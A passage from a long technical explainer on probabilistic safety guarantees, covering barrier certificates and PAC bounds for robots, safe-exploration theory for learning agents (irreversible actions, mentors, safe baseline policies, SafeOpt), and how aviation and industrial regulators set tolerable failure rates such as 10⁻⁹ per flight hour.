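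The robot now crosses an open square with the cycle lane along one side. At each step it moves one unit away from the lane with probability 2/3 and one unit towards it with probability 1/3. Let *B* = (1/2)^*d*, where *d* is the distance to the lane. In the lane, *d* is zero and *B* is 1. Anywhere else, *B* halves with probability 2/3 and doubles with probability 1/3, so its expected value after one step is (2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2)*B* = *B*, the same as its present value. All three conditions hold, so a robot that starts ten units from the lane has at most a (1/2)^10 chance, or about 0.1%, of ever entering it.

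This works only if the square has no far side. Suppose there is a wall 20 units from the lane, and the robot stands still whenever it would move into the wall. The robot is then certain to eventually take enough steps in a row towards the lane to enter it, as with the drone between its walls, so no barrier certificate can give a bound below 1. The function above breaks the third condition at the wall, where it rises on average, though only by about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷.

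The same argument gives the finite-horizon bound that Mathiesen and colleagues use, *γ* + *βN* for *N* steps, which allows for a rise of up to *β* per step. The bound is 0.13% over a delivery of 1,000 steps and 32% over a million steps without a return to the starting point. After about 3.1 million steps, it exceeds 1 and is useless.

Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, trace this approach to Kushner's work on stochastic stability. They also use a sharper bound for systems that tend to bring *B* back down. If the expected next value is at most *B*/*α* + *β*, with *α* greater than 1 and *αβ* no greater than *α* − 1, the chance of failure within *N* steps is at most 1 − (1 − *γ*)(1 − *β*)^*N*. For the drone in Gaussian noise, the function *x*²/4 gave a useless bound after 45 steps. With the same function,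 the sharper formula gives 64%, which is a valid probability but far too high for a drone that lasts five months on average.

A good function is hard to find. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, describe a system whose state halves at each step, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. It starts between 2 and 2.3, and the states from 1.6 to 1.9 are unsafe. In practice it jumps over them to somewhere near 1.1. Landing among them would take a disturbance of at least nine standard deviations, which has a probability below one in 10¹⁸. But the barrier they found among polynomials of degree three guaranteed only a 0.6% chance of safety. Degree six raised this to 10.8% and degree ten to 38.9%. Oumer and colleagues get better bounds by using several simple functions together.

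A poor guarantee is therefore weak evidence that a system is dangerous. Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025) study the opposite bound, an upper limit on the probability of safety, in *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems*. Together, the two bounds give an engineer an interval that contains the true probability. If the interval is wide, the next step is to look for better functions before redesigning the robot.

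### Two numbers that must stay separate

The calculation for the open square used known probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. An engineer who has only a sample of disturbances could certify a dangerous robot if that sample is unrepresentative. A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee therefore has two numbers. The first, *ε*, limits the probability of failure. The second, *δ*, limits the probability that the method produces a false guarantee. The confidence level is 1 − *δ*.

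Wu and colleagues, whose theorem ties safety over an infinite horizon to robust invariant sets, also provide a sampling procedure with such a guarantee:

1. Compute a robust invariant set inside the safe set. This takes the equations of motion and the limits on the disturbance, but no samples.
2. Draw *M* independent samples of the disturbance.
3. Find a function *h* that is at most zero outside the safe set. From every safe state outside the invariant set, each sampled disturbance must make *h* grow by at least a fixed factor.
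4. Certify the starting states where *h* is above a chosen positive level. From there *h* can grow at most *K* times before the system has to be in the invariant set, because *h* has a maximum outside it.

They prove that it is enough to take

*M* ≥ (2/*ε*)(ln(1/*δ*) + *m*),

where *m* is the number of coefficients that the search can adjust. With confidence at least 1 − *δ*, a new disturbance will then make *h* grow as required with probability at least 1 − *ε*, from any certified state outside the invariant set. The system needs at most *K* such steps, so it stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*K*. Here *ε* is a risk per step, and a reader who took it for the total risk would be too optimistic.

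For the disc described earlier, Wu and colleagues set *ε* to 0.03 and *δ* to 0.001. The guarantee is 97% for states that need one step to reach the invariant set, 86% for those that need five and 63% for those that need fifteen. The certified states cover 87% of the disc, far more than the invariant set covers alone. If a method had no invariant set to reach and had to allow for a 3% risk at every step, its guarantee would be less than 5% after 100 steps.

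Reducing *ε* also takes far more samples than reducing *δ*. A full polynomial of degree four in two variables has 15 coefficients, and the computer implementation adds one more quantity to adjust, so the formula requires 1,528 samples. Making *δ* a thousand times smaller raises this to 1,988, while making *ε* a thousand times smaller raises it to about 1.5 million. A developer could therefore advertise an impressive confidence level by adding a few hundred samples, even though the permitted failure probability was still 3% per step.

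Two guarantees can have the same sum of *ε* and *δ* but carry different risks. Suppose one per-delivery guarantee for a delivery robot has *ε* = 0.1% and *δ* = 1%, and another has *ε* = 1% and *δ* = 0.1%. In 1,000 deliveries, the first allows one bad delivery on average and the second allows ten. But the method behind the first produces a false guarantee up to one time in a hundred, compared with up to one in a thousand for the second. A false guarantee is false for every robot of that design on every delivery. More deliveries average out the chance failures that *ε* describes, but they don't make up for an unlucky original sample.

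Readers can't tell from a letter alone which quantity it stands for. Liu and colleagues write *δ* for the probability of failure, so their "1 − *δ* guarantee" refers to the probability of avoiding failure, not a confidence level.

### The parts of a complete requirement

A complete requirement for the delivery robot might read as follows:

- **Event:** any part of the robot enters the cycle lane.
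- **Horizon:** one delivery of at most 1,000 steps.
- **Probability:** at most 0.1%.
- **Confidence:** at least 99.9%, for a bound estimated from samples.
- **Assumptions:** the robot starts at least ten units from the lane, its equations of motion are correct, and the sampled disturbances are independent and come from the same conditions as the deliveries.

The assumptions are the easiest part to leave out, and neither *ε* nor *δ* accounts for them. If the engineers took their samples in summer, the guarantee no longer holds when ice on the pavement changes the distribution of disturbances, however many samples they took. A robot that keeps learning can also invalidate the guarantee in good weather, because its controller is part of the equations in the proof. Each change to what it has learned therefore requires a new certificate.

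## Learning agents that cannot know in advance which actions are fatal

The safety proofs for the drone and the delivery robot rely on known equations of motion, but a learner may have to act without them. For example, a robot might have to start a plant by pressing one of two identical, unlabelled switches. One makes the plant run well forever, and the other wrecks it beyond repair. The robot has no manual and has never seen another plant.

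*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The left switch is safe in one possible world, and the right switch is safe in the other. The robot has observed the same things in both worlds, so the probability *p* that it presses the left switch is also the same. It wrecks the plant with probability 1 − *p* in the first world and *p* in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one world the robot wrecks the plant with probability one half or more.

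A robot can avoid wrecking the plant by refusing to press anything, but then the plant never runs. If refusing also counts as an error, and the robot refuses with probability *r*, its error probabilities in the two worlds add up to 1 + *r*.

Nothing in either world is random, so this risk comes entirely from the robot's ignorance, unlike the drone's risk, which came from the air. The risk also compounds with each choice. If the plant has ten such pairs of switches, and the good switch in one pair reveals nothing about the others, then for every robot there is some arrangement in which it gets through all ten with probability at most 1 in 1,024.

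One half is the worst case. A robot with strong evidence that the left switch is the good one can do much better, so the practical question is how to get such evidence when trying the switches is too dangerous.

### The assumption that mistakes can be undone

Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that no mistake is permanent. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) calls an environment ergodic if every state can be reached from every other state under some policy. In such an environment, an algorithm can try every action and recover from the bad ones, so theorists can prove that its regret, the reward it misses compared with the best policy, becomes negligible per step. The assumption suits a program learning chess, which can start a new game after every loss, but not a surgical robot, whose mistakes can kill a patient.

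The assumption can also take less obvious forms. Some theorists reset the learner to a starting state after every episode. Others, as Plaut and colleagues point out, compare the learner only with the best policy from its current state. By that standard, a robot that has wrecked the plant counts as performing perfectly from then on, because no action it takes can make a difference.

Moldovan and Abbeel replaced the assumption of ergodicity with a requirement that the robot be able to get home. A policy is safe at the 98% level, for example, if operators who recall the robot at a random time can get it back with probability at least 98%. A single return policy has to achieve this across all the worlds the robot considers possible. Suppose the way back from a valley is to the north on one map and to the south on another, the maps are equally likely, and a wrong turn is irreversible. Entering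 the valley is unsafe even though a way back certainly exists, because the robot would have to guess the direction, as in Heaven or Hell, and would get back with a probability of only 50%.

Deciding whether any policy meets such a requirement is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, and tested it on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. An ordinary exploration algorithm soon got stuck in a crater, having reduced the entropy of its terrain map (a measure of uncertainty) by 3,214. Their method reduced it by 7,680 at a safety level of 98%, 12,660 at 90% and 35,975 at 70%. At 100%, safe exploration was impossible. The rover therefore learned more with some caution than with none, but it learned less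 as the safety level rose from 70% to 98%.

### An agent that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examined what happens to a very ambitious learner when some mistakes are permanent. They proved that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment will, with probability one, eventually either meet its destruction or lose all access to it. The terms need exact definitions:

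- An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, based on the whole history and the agent's latest action. It is computable if a program can calculate those probabilities to any desired accuracy.
- The value of a policy is its expected future reward, with distant rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best possible value from its current position shrinks to zero with probability one.
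- An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognizable situation keeps recurring from which a fixed plan would cause the event, within a fixed number of steps, with at least a fixed positive probability. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible.

The theorem also assumes "No Heaven" about the true environment, meaning that no course of action has a value that approaches 1, so near-maximal rewards forever are out of reach. Under these assumptions, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability one. This applies to the agent's own destruction, and Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if its destruction has become inaccessible. Incapacitation is not necessarily a good outcome, since an autopilot that has no way of crashing the aircraft, for example, is probably no longer flying it.

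The proof works by showing that the agent has to try everything:

1. Choose any action and any recognizable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent takes the action in that situation only *n* times and then never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the agent takes the action there for the (*n* + 1)th time. After that, it pays the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable too.
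3. The agent never takes that step, so its experience is the same in both environments and it behaves the same way.
4. In the second environment, the best possible value is 1 every time the situation recurs. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap never closes, which contradicts the agent's guaranteed optimality.
5. The agent must therefore take the action in that situation infinitely often. Induction extends this from single actions to plans of any length.
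6. If destruction remains accessible, one of those plans destroys the agent with probability at least *ε* at each attempt. The chance of surviving *N* separate attempts is at most (1 − *ε*)^*N*, which tends to zero.

The last step resembles the exit proof for the drone, since both depend on a recurring risk of at least some minimum size. The drone could not avoid the wind, but this agent keeps taking risks because it can never rule out that the next attempt will lead to paradise. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would lead to flight, never tried it, and worried about what might be going to waste.

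A weaker version of the theorem covers agents whose gap closes only on average. Neither version specifies when the destruction happens, and both apply only to agents required to be optimal in every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent without this requirement, AIXI, an idealized agent that weighs all computable environments by their prior probability and maximizes expected reward. AIXI may decide at some point that further exploration isn't worthwhile.

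In their example, one action always pays 1/2. The other has a 50% prior probability of never paying; otherwise, it pays nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent values a reward 10% less for each step it is delayed. Trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever pay falls to 1 in 103. Another trial is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying it and never discovers a payoff that begins at step 200.

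Giving up exploration does not make an agent safe, since an early trial can be fatal too. The theorem rules out one ambitious goal that most engineers never had. It does not apply when a designer can exclude most environments in advance, because the machine obeys known physics or comes with a reliable warning about cliffs, though the designer still needs a source for that knowledge.

### Asking a mentor

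The learner could ask someone who already knows which actions are fatal. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that meets a new situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates an action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, but the agent never observes this probability. The product of these probabilities across rounds is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and the agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. They assume that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation adds risk at most proportional to the distance between the two situations.

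The agent should also become self-sufficient, meaning that the share of rounds in which it asks for help tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. The first theorem is that no algorithm can achieve this safely in general. In the worst case, the regret of any such agent tends to 1, which means it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor is certain to avoid.

The proof divides the range of situations into many narrow sections, each with its own correct action, unrelated to the others. With 10,000 sections and a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 times can learn the correct action for at most a tenth of the sections. In the others it has to guess, and it guesses wrong in about half, or about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong action is only slightly dangerous because the sections are narrow. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the average risk is 1 in 40,000. Over 450,000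 rounds, however, the risks add up to 11.25, which leaves a chance of survival of about 1 in 77,000.

The second theorem is positive. The agent's regret and its rate of asking both tend to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. The algorithm has two parts:

- It gives more weight to the candidate policies that have matched the mentor's past answers, which keeps the number of mistakes low.
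- It asks for help whenever the situation is far from every recorded case in which the mentor took the action that it is about to take. This keeps each mistake cheap.

The bound on regret and the number of questions both rise steeply with the number of quantities that describe a situation. With one quantity, the bound shrinks like *T*^(−1/3) over *T* rounds and the number of questions grows like *T*^(5/6). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound after a million rounds is 1%, and the agent asks questions in 10% of them. With ten quantities, the bound is 52%, the agent asks in 72% of rounds, and halving the bound takes about two million times as many rounds. A camera image has far more than ten quantities, so the result would be of little use to a driverless car without a very compact description of what the car sees.

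In this model the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues later extended the result to agents that must also earn high reward in environments with irreversible actions, an unlimited number of states and no resets. Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, Mentee, that explores only by handing control to a mentor. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more, and in the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor.

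None of these agents is guaranteed to be safer than its mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it. A person may never carry out some dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognize the danger when a machine proposes it. Cohen and colleagues therefore doubt that a mentor who only vetoes actions would be enough in complex environments.

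### Starting from a known safe policy

As the number of AI systems grows, giving each one a human supervisor may become impractical. A learner could instead start with a known safe policy, such as driving slowly and cautiously, and depart from it only as the data allow.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm for a system with finitely many states that learns over repeated episodes. The constraint is a limit on the expected total cost of an episode, and the learner knows a policy whose expected cost is strictly below that limit. The algorithm estimates rewards optimistically and costs pessimistically, adding a margin to the costs that shrinks as data accumulate. It repeats the known policy until the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and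 the limit. After that, it runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, no policy the algorithm runs has an expected cost above the limit.

That is what "zero constraint violation" means in this literature. The designer can make *δ* as small as desired, but not zero. Harm can still occur in individual episodes, because the limit applies to an average. The limit cannot be zero either, because costs are never negative, so no policy could have an expected cost strictly below zero.

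*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) identifies two assumptions that such results generally need: the violation at any one step has a maximum, and the safe policy stays below the limit by a known amount. Suppose a delivery counts as one violation if the robot enters the cycle lane at all, the limit is an expected 0.01 violations per delivery, and the known policy averages 0.004. The robot could then use an untested policy for 0.6% of its deliveries and stay within the limit, even if that policy took it into the lane every time. This may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a startled cyclist, but not if the untested policy could destroy the only plant.

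The proof also relies on very conservative margins. Suppose a toy problem has ten states, two actions and ten steps per episode, with a cost limit of 1 and a known policy whose cost is 0.5. For 99% confidence over a billion episodes, the formulas of Liu and colleagues keep the learner on the known policy for more than 580 million episodes before it may try anything else. Few engineers would wait that long, so they would be tempted to use smaller margins that the proof doesn't cover.

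If the learner knows only that a safe policy exists and how far below the limit it stays, a second algorithm by Liu and colleagues keeps the total violation below a constant, no matter how many episodes follow. Episodes below the limit can offset episodes above it in that total. This guarantee is good for a factory that occasionally overheats, but it would not have saved the plant with two switches, where a single violation is fatal.

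Liaw and Plaut dropped the assumption that losses have a maximum. Their agent can either carry out its existing policy or abstain, which is always harmless but teaches it nothing. They show that no algorithm can guarantee good results if every situation is very unfamiliar, because acting might always be beneficial or might be ruinous, and the agent can only find out which by acting. If the situations come from a fixed distribution and the policy works well in familiar cases, an agent that acts only near those cases can learn successfully. This approach requires a harmless option, which a driverless car on a motorway lacks because stopping is dangerous too.

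### Expanding a safe region step by step

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, starts with a few settings known to be safe and works outwards. Researchers have used it and its variants to tune drone controllers and deep brain stimulators, among other things. Suppose engineers are tuning one setting of a drone's controller on a scale from 0 to 20. Each test flight gives a noisy performance score, and a true score below 50 is unsafe. They know that setting 4 is safe and that the true score never changes by more than 10 points per unit of the setting, a limit called a Lipschitz constant. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

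1. Fit a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For every setting, it gives an estimate of the score and a standard deviation. The algorithm forms an interval of *β* standard deviations on either side of the estimate. At setting 4, say, this gives 70 ± 8, or 62 to 78.
2. Keep only the part of each interval that agrees with all earlier intervals for that setting. As *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) explains, this ensures that the certified region never shrinks.
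3. Certify the neighbours. The score at setting 4 is at least 62, which is 12 points above the threshold, so every setting within 1.2 units is safe. The certified region now runs from 2.8 to 5.2.
4. List the certified settings that might be the best so far, and those that might extend the region if their scores turned out to be high.
5. Test the setting on the list with the widest interval. If this is 5.2 and the new interval is 74 to 86, the margin is at least 24 points and the region extends to 7.6.
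6. Repeat from step 1.

If all the intervals contain the true scores, no test flight is unsafe, but the algorithm may never find the best setting. Suppose scores are below 50 between settings 9 and 11 but climb to 90 at setting 15. The region can't extend past 9, because certifying a setting on the far side would require a test inside the gap. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) notes this weakness. Another weakness, according to *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), is that SafeOpt spends tests expanding the region in directions already known to be inferior.

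The guarantee also depends on the numbers the engineers supply. If the score can actually change by 20 points per unit, the true score at 5.2 could be as low as 38, and the first flight away from the starting point could end in a crash.

The value of *β* is an even bigger problem. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that every implementation they knew of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the theoretically valid *β* with a rule of thumb, often 2. An interval of two standard deviations on either side of the mean contains a single normal variable about 95% of the time, but SafeOpt's safety guarantee requires all its intervals to be right at once, at every setting and after every test. In their simulations, such rules produced intervals that missed the true function even in fairly easy cases.

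A valid *β* is the sum of a noise term and an upper bound on the function's "RKHS norm", which measures how rough the function is by the standards of the statistical model. If the engineers assume a norm of 2 and it is really 6, every interval should extend four more standard deviations in each direction. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can currently derive a reliable bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. In their experiments, a wrong bound led to significant safety violations. They conclude that, as long as safety depends on this bound, nobody can ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice.

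Their alternative, LoSBO, bases safety only on a Lipschitz constant and an upper limit on measurement noise. If a test of setting 4 gives a score of 70 and the noise is never more than 5, the true score is at least 65 and every setting within 1.5 units is safe. This conclusion is certain if both limits are correct. Engineers can sometimes derive a Lipschitz constant from physics or detailed simulations, but they do not yet have a reliable way to bound the norm. However, the noise limit is as hard to verify as it was for the air around the drone.

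*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the norm from data, with statistical guarantees, and applies the method to a real inverted pendulum. Some assumption is still needed, because no finite set of measurements can rule out a narrow, deep dip between two of them.

### What recent "zero violation" results assume

Newer work extends these guarantees to harder problems. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for resets, letting a simulated racing car learn in one continuous run. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) checks each policy against many sampled models of the world and tests the method on real robots. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) handles several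 conflicting objectives. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to training on human judgments. In its language-model experiment, every constraint held throughout training, while a standard method repeatedly broke one.

All four guarantees hold with high probability, and each depends on knowledge that the learner has from the start:

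| Work | Safe starting point | Other main assumptions | What stays within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prajapat and colleagues | A set of states in which the system can remain safely | Known norm bound, bounded noise | Every state and control input |
| Vignola and colleagues | A policy that is safe, with a margin, under every plausible model | Known norm bound, Gaussian noise | Expected cost per episode |
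| Li and colleagues | A strictly safe policy and its costs | Finitely many states and actions | Expected costs of every policy run |
| Chen and colleagues | A policy that meets every threshold with a margin | Known relation between human judgments and harmlessness scores | Expected harmlessness of every policy run |

Vignola and colleagues explain that without prior knowledge safe exploration is "generally ill-posed", since nothing could certify any policy as safe. Li and colleagues show that a learner that knows a safe policy but not its costs can still have zero violation if it estimates those costs cautiously. If it knows neither, it has to find a safe policy by experiment, and their method guarantees only that the total violation stays within a constant bound.

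As with the drone, the stronger guarantee requires bounded noise. Prajapat and colleagues assume bounded noise and guarantee that every state stays within limits indefinitely. Vignola and colleagues allow Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, and guarantee only that the average cost of a fixed-length episode stays within a limit.

The proofs also still don't fully cover the programs that people run. Vignola and colleagues give a formula for how many sampled models are enough for their guarantee. For a system with four state variables and a norm bound of 3, 99% confidence requires at least 300 million sampled models. They report that far fewer produce safe policies in practice, so the evidence that a version with fewer samples is safe comes mainly from tests.

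## Civil aircraft and the setting of tolerable risk

The learning algorithms in the previous section can keep a robot below a given limit, such as an expected 0.01 violations per delivery, but the proofs don't show whether that limit is low enough. Regulators have had to decide how much risk is tolerable for aircraft, factories and food. Their most famous limit is for airliners, where no catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability above about one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹, per flight hour.

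### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to the 1960s, when British regulators were writing requirements for Concorde. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recounts the derivation in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for makers of large aircraft:

1. Airliners at the time had roughly one severe accident per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. The regulators estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused about 10% of these accidents. They reasoned that a new design should do no worse, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together.
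3. Checking that total would have meant analysing every system on the aircraft at once, which was impractical. The regulators therefore supposed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷/100 = 10⁻⁹.

The third step is the weakest. European regulators wrote in *AMJ 25.1309*, an older version of their guidance, that they had assumed the figure of about 100 "arbitrarily". If an aircraft really had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause accidents at the same rate as all causes combined did in the 1960s. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, but it says the probabilities are not accident-rate goals.

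A probability "per flight hour" is an average over a typical flight, so it can depend on how long the flight is. Suppose a failure can happen only at landing, with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per landing. On an aircraft that makes ten-hour flights, this comes to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within the limit of 10⁻⁹. On one that makes one-hour flights, it is five times the limit, although each landing is equally dangerous.

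The FAA calls a failure condition that meets the limit "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur in the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. This definition fits a small fleet well. If 500 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 45 million hours in all, and a failure condition at the limit has a 4% chance of ever occurring. The definition fits a fleet of 5,000 less well, because the chance rises to 36%.

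### Severity and permitted probability

The FAA classifies failure conditions by the severity of their effects and requires more severe ones to be less probable. It has harmonized its terms with those of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose corresponding guidance is AMC 25.1309.

| Failure condition | Typical effects | Permitted probability | Average per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
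| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | Any | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Much smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

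The limits are approximate, and for the two strictest, the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the stated value. It does not accept a calculation alone, because the inputs are uncertain and experience may show that a supposedly impossible failure does happen.

The manufacturer must also ensure that no single failure would be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is. Even if engineers calculate that a bolt will break once in a trillion hours, they must design the aircraft to survive the break. The FAA makes narrow exceptions, for example when it agrees that a failure is so physically implausible that it will never happen.

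Catastrophes therefore normally require several failures at once, and their probability depends on whether those failures are independent. Suppose a flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours. Three independent computers would all fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻¹², a thousandth of the limit. But if one failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables all three, such as a fault in a shared power supply, the probability is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the limit. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

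Much also depends on how the manufacturer classifies a failure. Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software that could push the nose down based on readings from one sensor. Boeing had not classified a false activation of this software as catastrophic, so the rule against single failures did not apply. False sensor readings led to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people.

### Why software gets no failure probability

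The 737 MAX software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong. Running the same program on three computers does not protect against such an error, because every copy contains it.

Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails by running many pumps until they wear out. Software doesn't wear out. A bug is present from the first flight and causes a failure whenever certain inputs occur. Anyone who knew which inputs those were would fix the bug rather than estimate how often they occur. Testing can't provide the failure rate either, because confirming a rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour would take far too long. Makers of driverless cars face the same problem.

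The FAA still accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems. For complex ones, it notes, either nobody can identify every possible state or there would be too many tests to run. It therefore asks for "development assurance", a planned process for finding and correcting errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. The worse the possible effects, the more rigorous the process must be. The industry's software standard, DO-178C, has five levels, from E for software with no effect on safety to A for software that could cause a catastrophe. Level D has 26 objectives. Level A has 71, and somebody other than the developer must check many of them.

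Level A therefore reflects a judgement that the checking it requires is enough for software on which lives depend. It is not a measured failure rate, and nobody can deduce the 10⁻⁹ figure from it. The long safety record of airliners supports the judgement for hand-written software.

### What regulators propose for learned components

In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA notes that conventional methods assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the design, but nobody writes a neural network's behaviour line by line. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, give the example of test coverage. Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, because untested code may hide errors. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree,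 so a single test can reach 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to the data and the training. Developers have to document where their data came from, test the trained model on independent data, and show that small changes to its inputs don't cause large changes in its outputs. EASA also wants quantified bounds on the model's performance on new inputs. These bounds bring back the probabilities that development assurance let software developers avoid. They also involve *ε* and *δ* from the delivery robot's guarantee and rely on the assumption that future inputs will resemble the sample.

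Both regulators are starting with low-stakes uses. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only components trained in advance on labelled examples, and none in items that require level A or B. A developer can't get a lower level by arguing that the network is a small part of a larger system. The FAA has worked through a trial case with Collins Aerospace, whose neural network recommends a cruising altitude. This is a level D function, and the pilot can ignore the advice.

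The FAA separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. Its first approvals will cover only learned AI, so the agents in the previous section that learn as they act are excluded for now. This avoids the problem with the delivery robot, which needed a new certificate every time what it had learned changed.

EASA published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a proposed new issue of its technical guidance in June 2026. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The detailed methods are less settled. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were drafting a joint standard for learned components, which they hoped to publish in June 2026. That month a report for the US government, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine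 Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still described uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. Researchers have also begun to work on the hardest case, and *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* considers how a learned component might meet level A.

### Factories and power stations

Outside aviation, many engineers use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety functions such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical reactor. It has four safety integrity levels. For functions in continuous or frequent use, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour:

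| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper end, one failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 years |

The strict end of integrity level 4 matches the limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft. However, the aircraft limit applies to a condition of the whole aircraft, which may involve several systems, while an integrity level applies to one safety function. As in aviation, the numerical limits cover random hardware failures, and software has to meet requirements on its development process.

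For a function that is rarely needed, IEC 61508 instead limits the probability that it fails on demand. Suppose the pressure in a reactor rises dangerously once in five years and would kill an operator without a shutdown. If the company will accept one such death in 10,000 years, the shutdown may fail at most once in 2,000 demands. That falls in level 3, which covers failure probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. With a target of one death in 1,000 years, level 2 would be enough. The engineer can calculate the level only after the target has been chosen, which the standard leaves to companies and regulators.

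Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has published such targets, beginning with nuclear power. In February 1988, after Sir Frank Layfield's report on a proposed nuclear power station, HSE issued a document that compared nuclear risks with others and explained the standards it applied. It extended the scheme to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). When the 2001 document appeared, the chair of the Health and Safety Commission said that risks "cannot, and should not, be eliminated", according to EHS Today's *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks*.

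The scheme divides a person's annual risk of death into three regions:

- **Unacceptable:** above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom somebody imposes the risk for the wider good.
- **Tolerable:** between those limits and 1 in a million, but only if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.
- **Broadly acceptable:** below 1 in a million for anyone.

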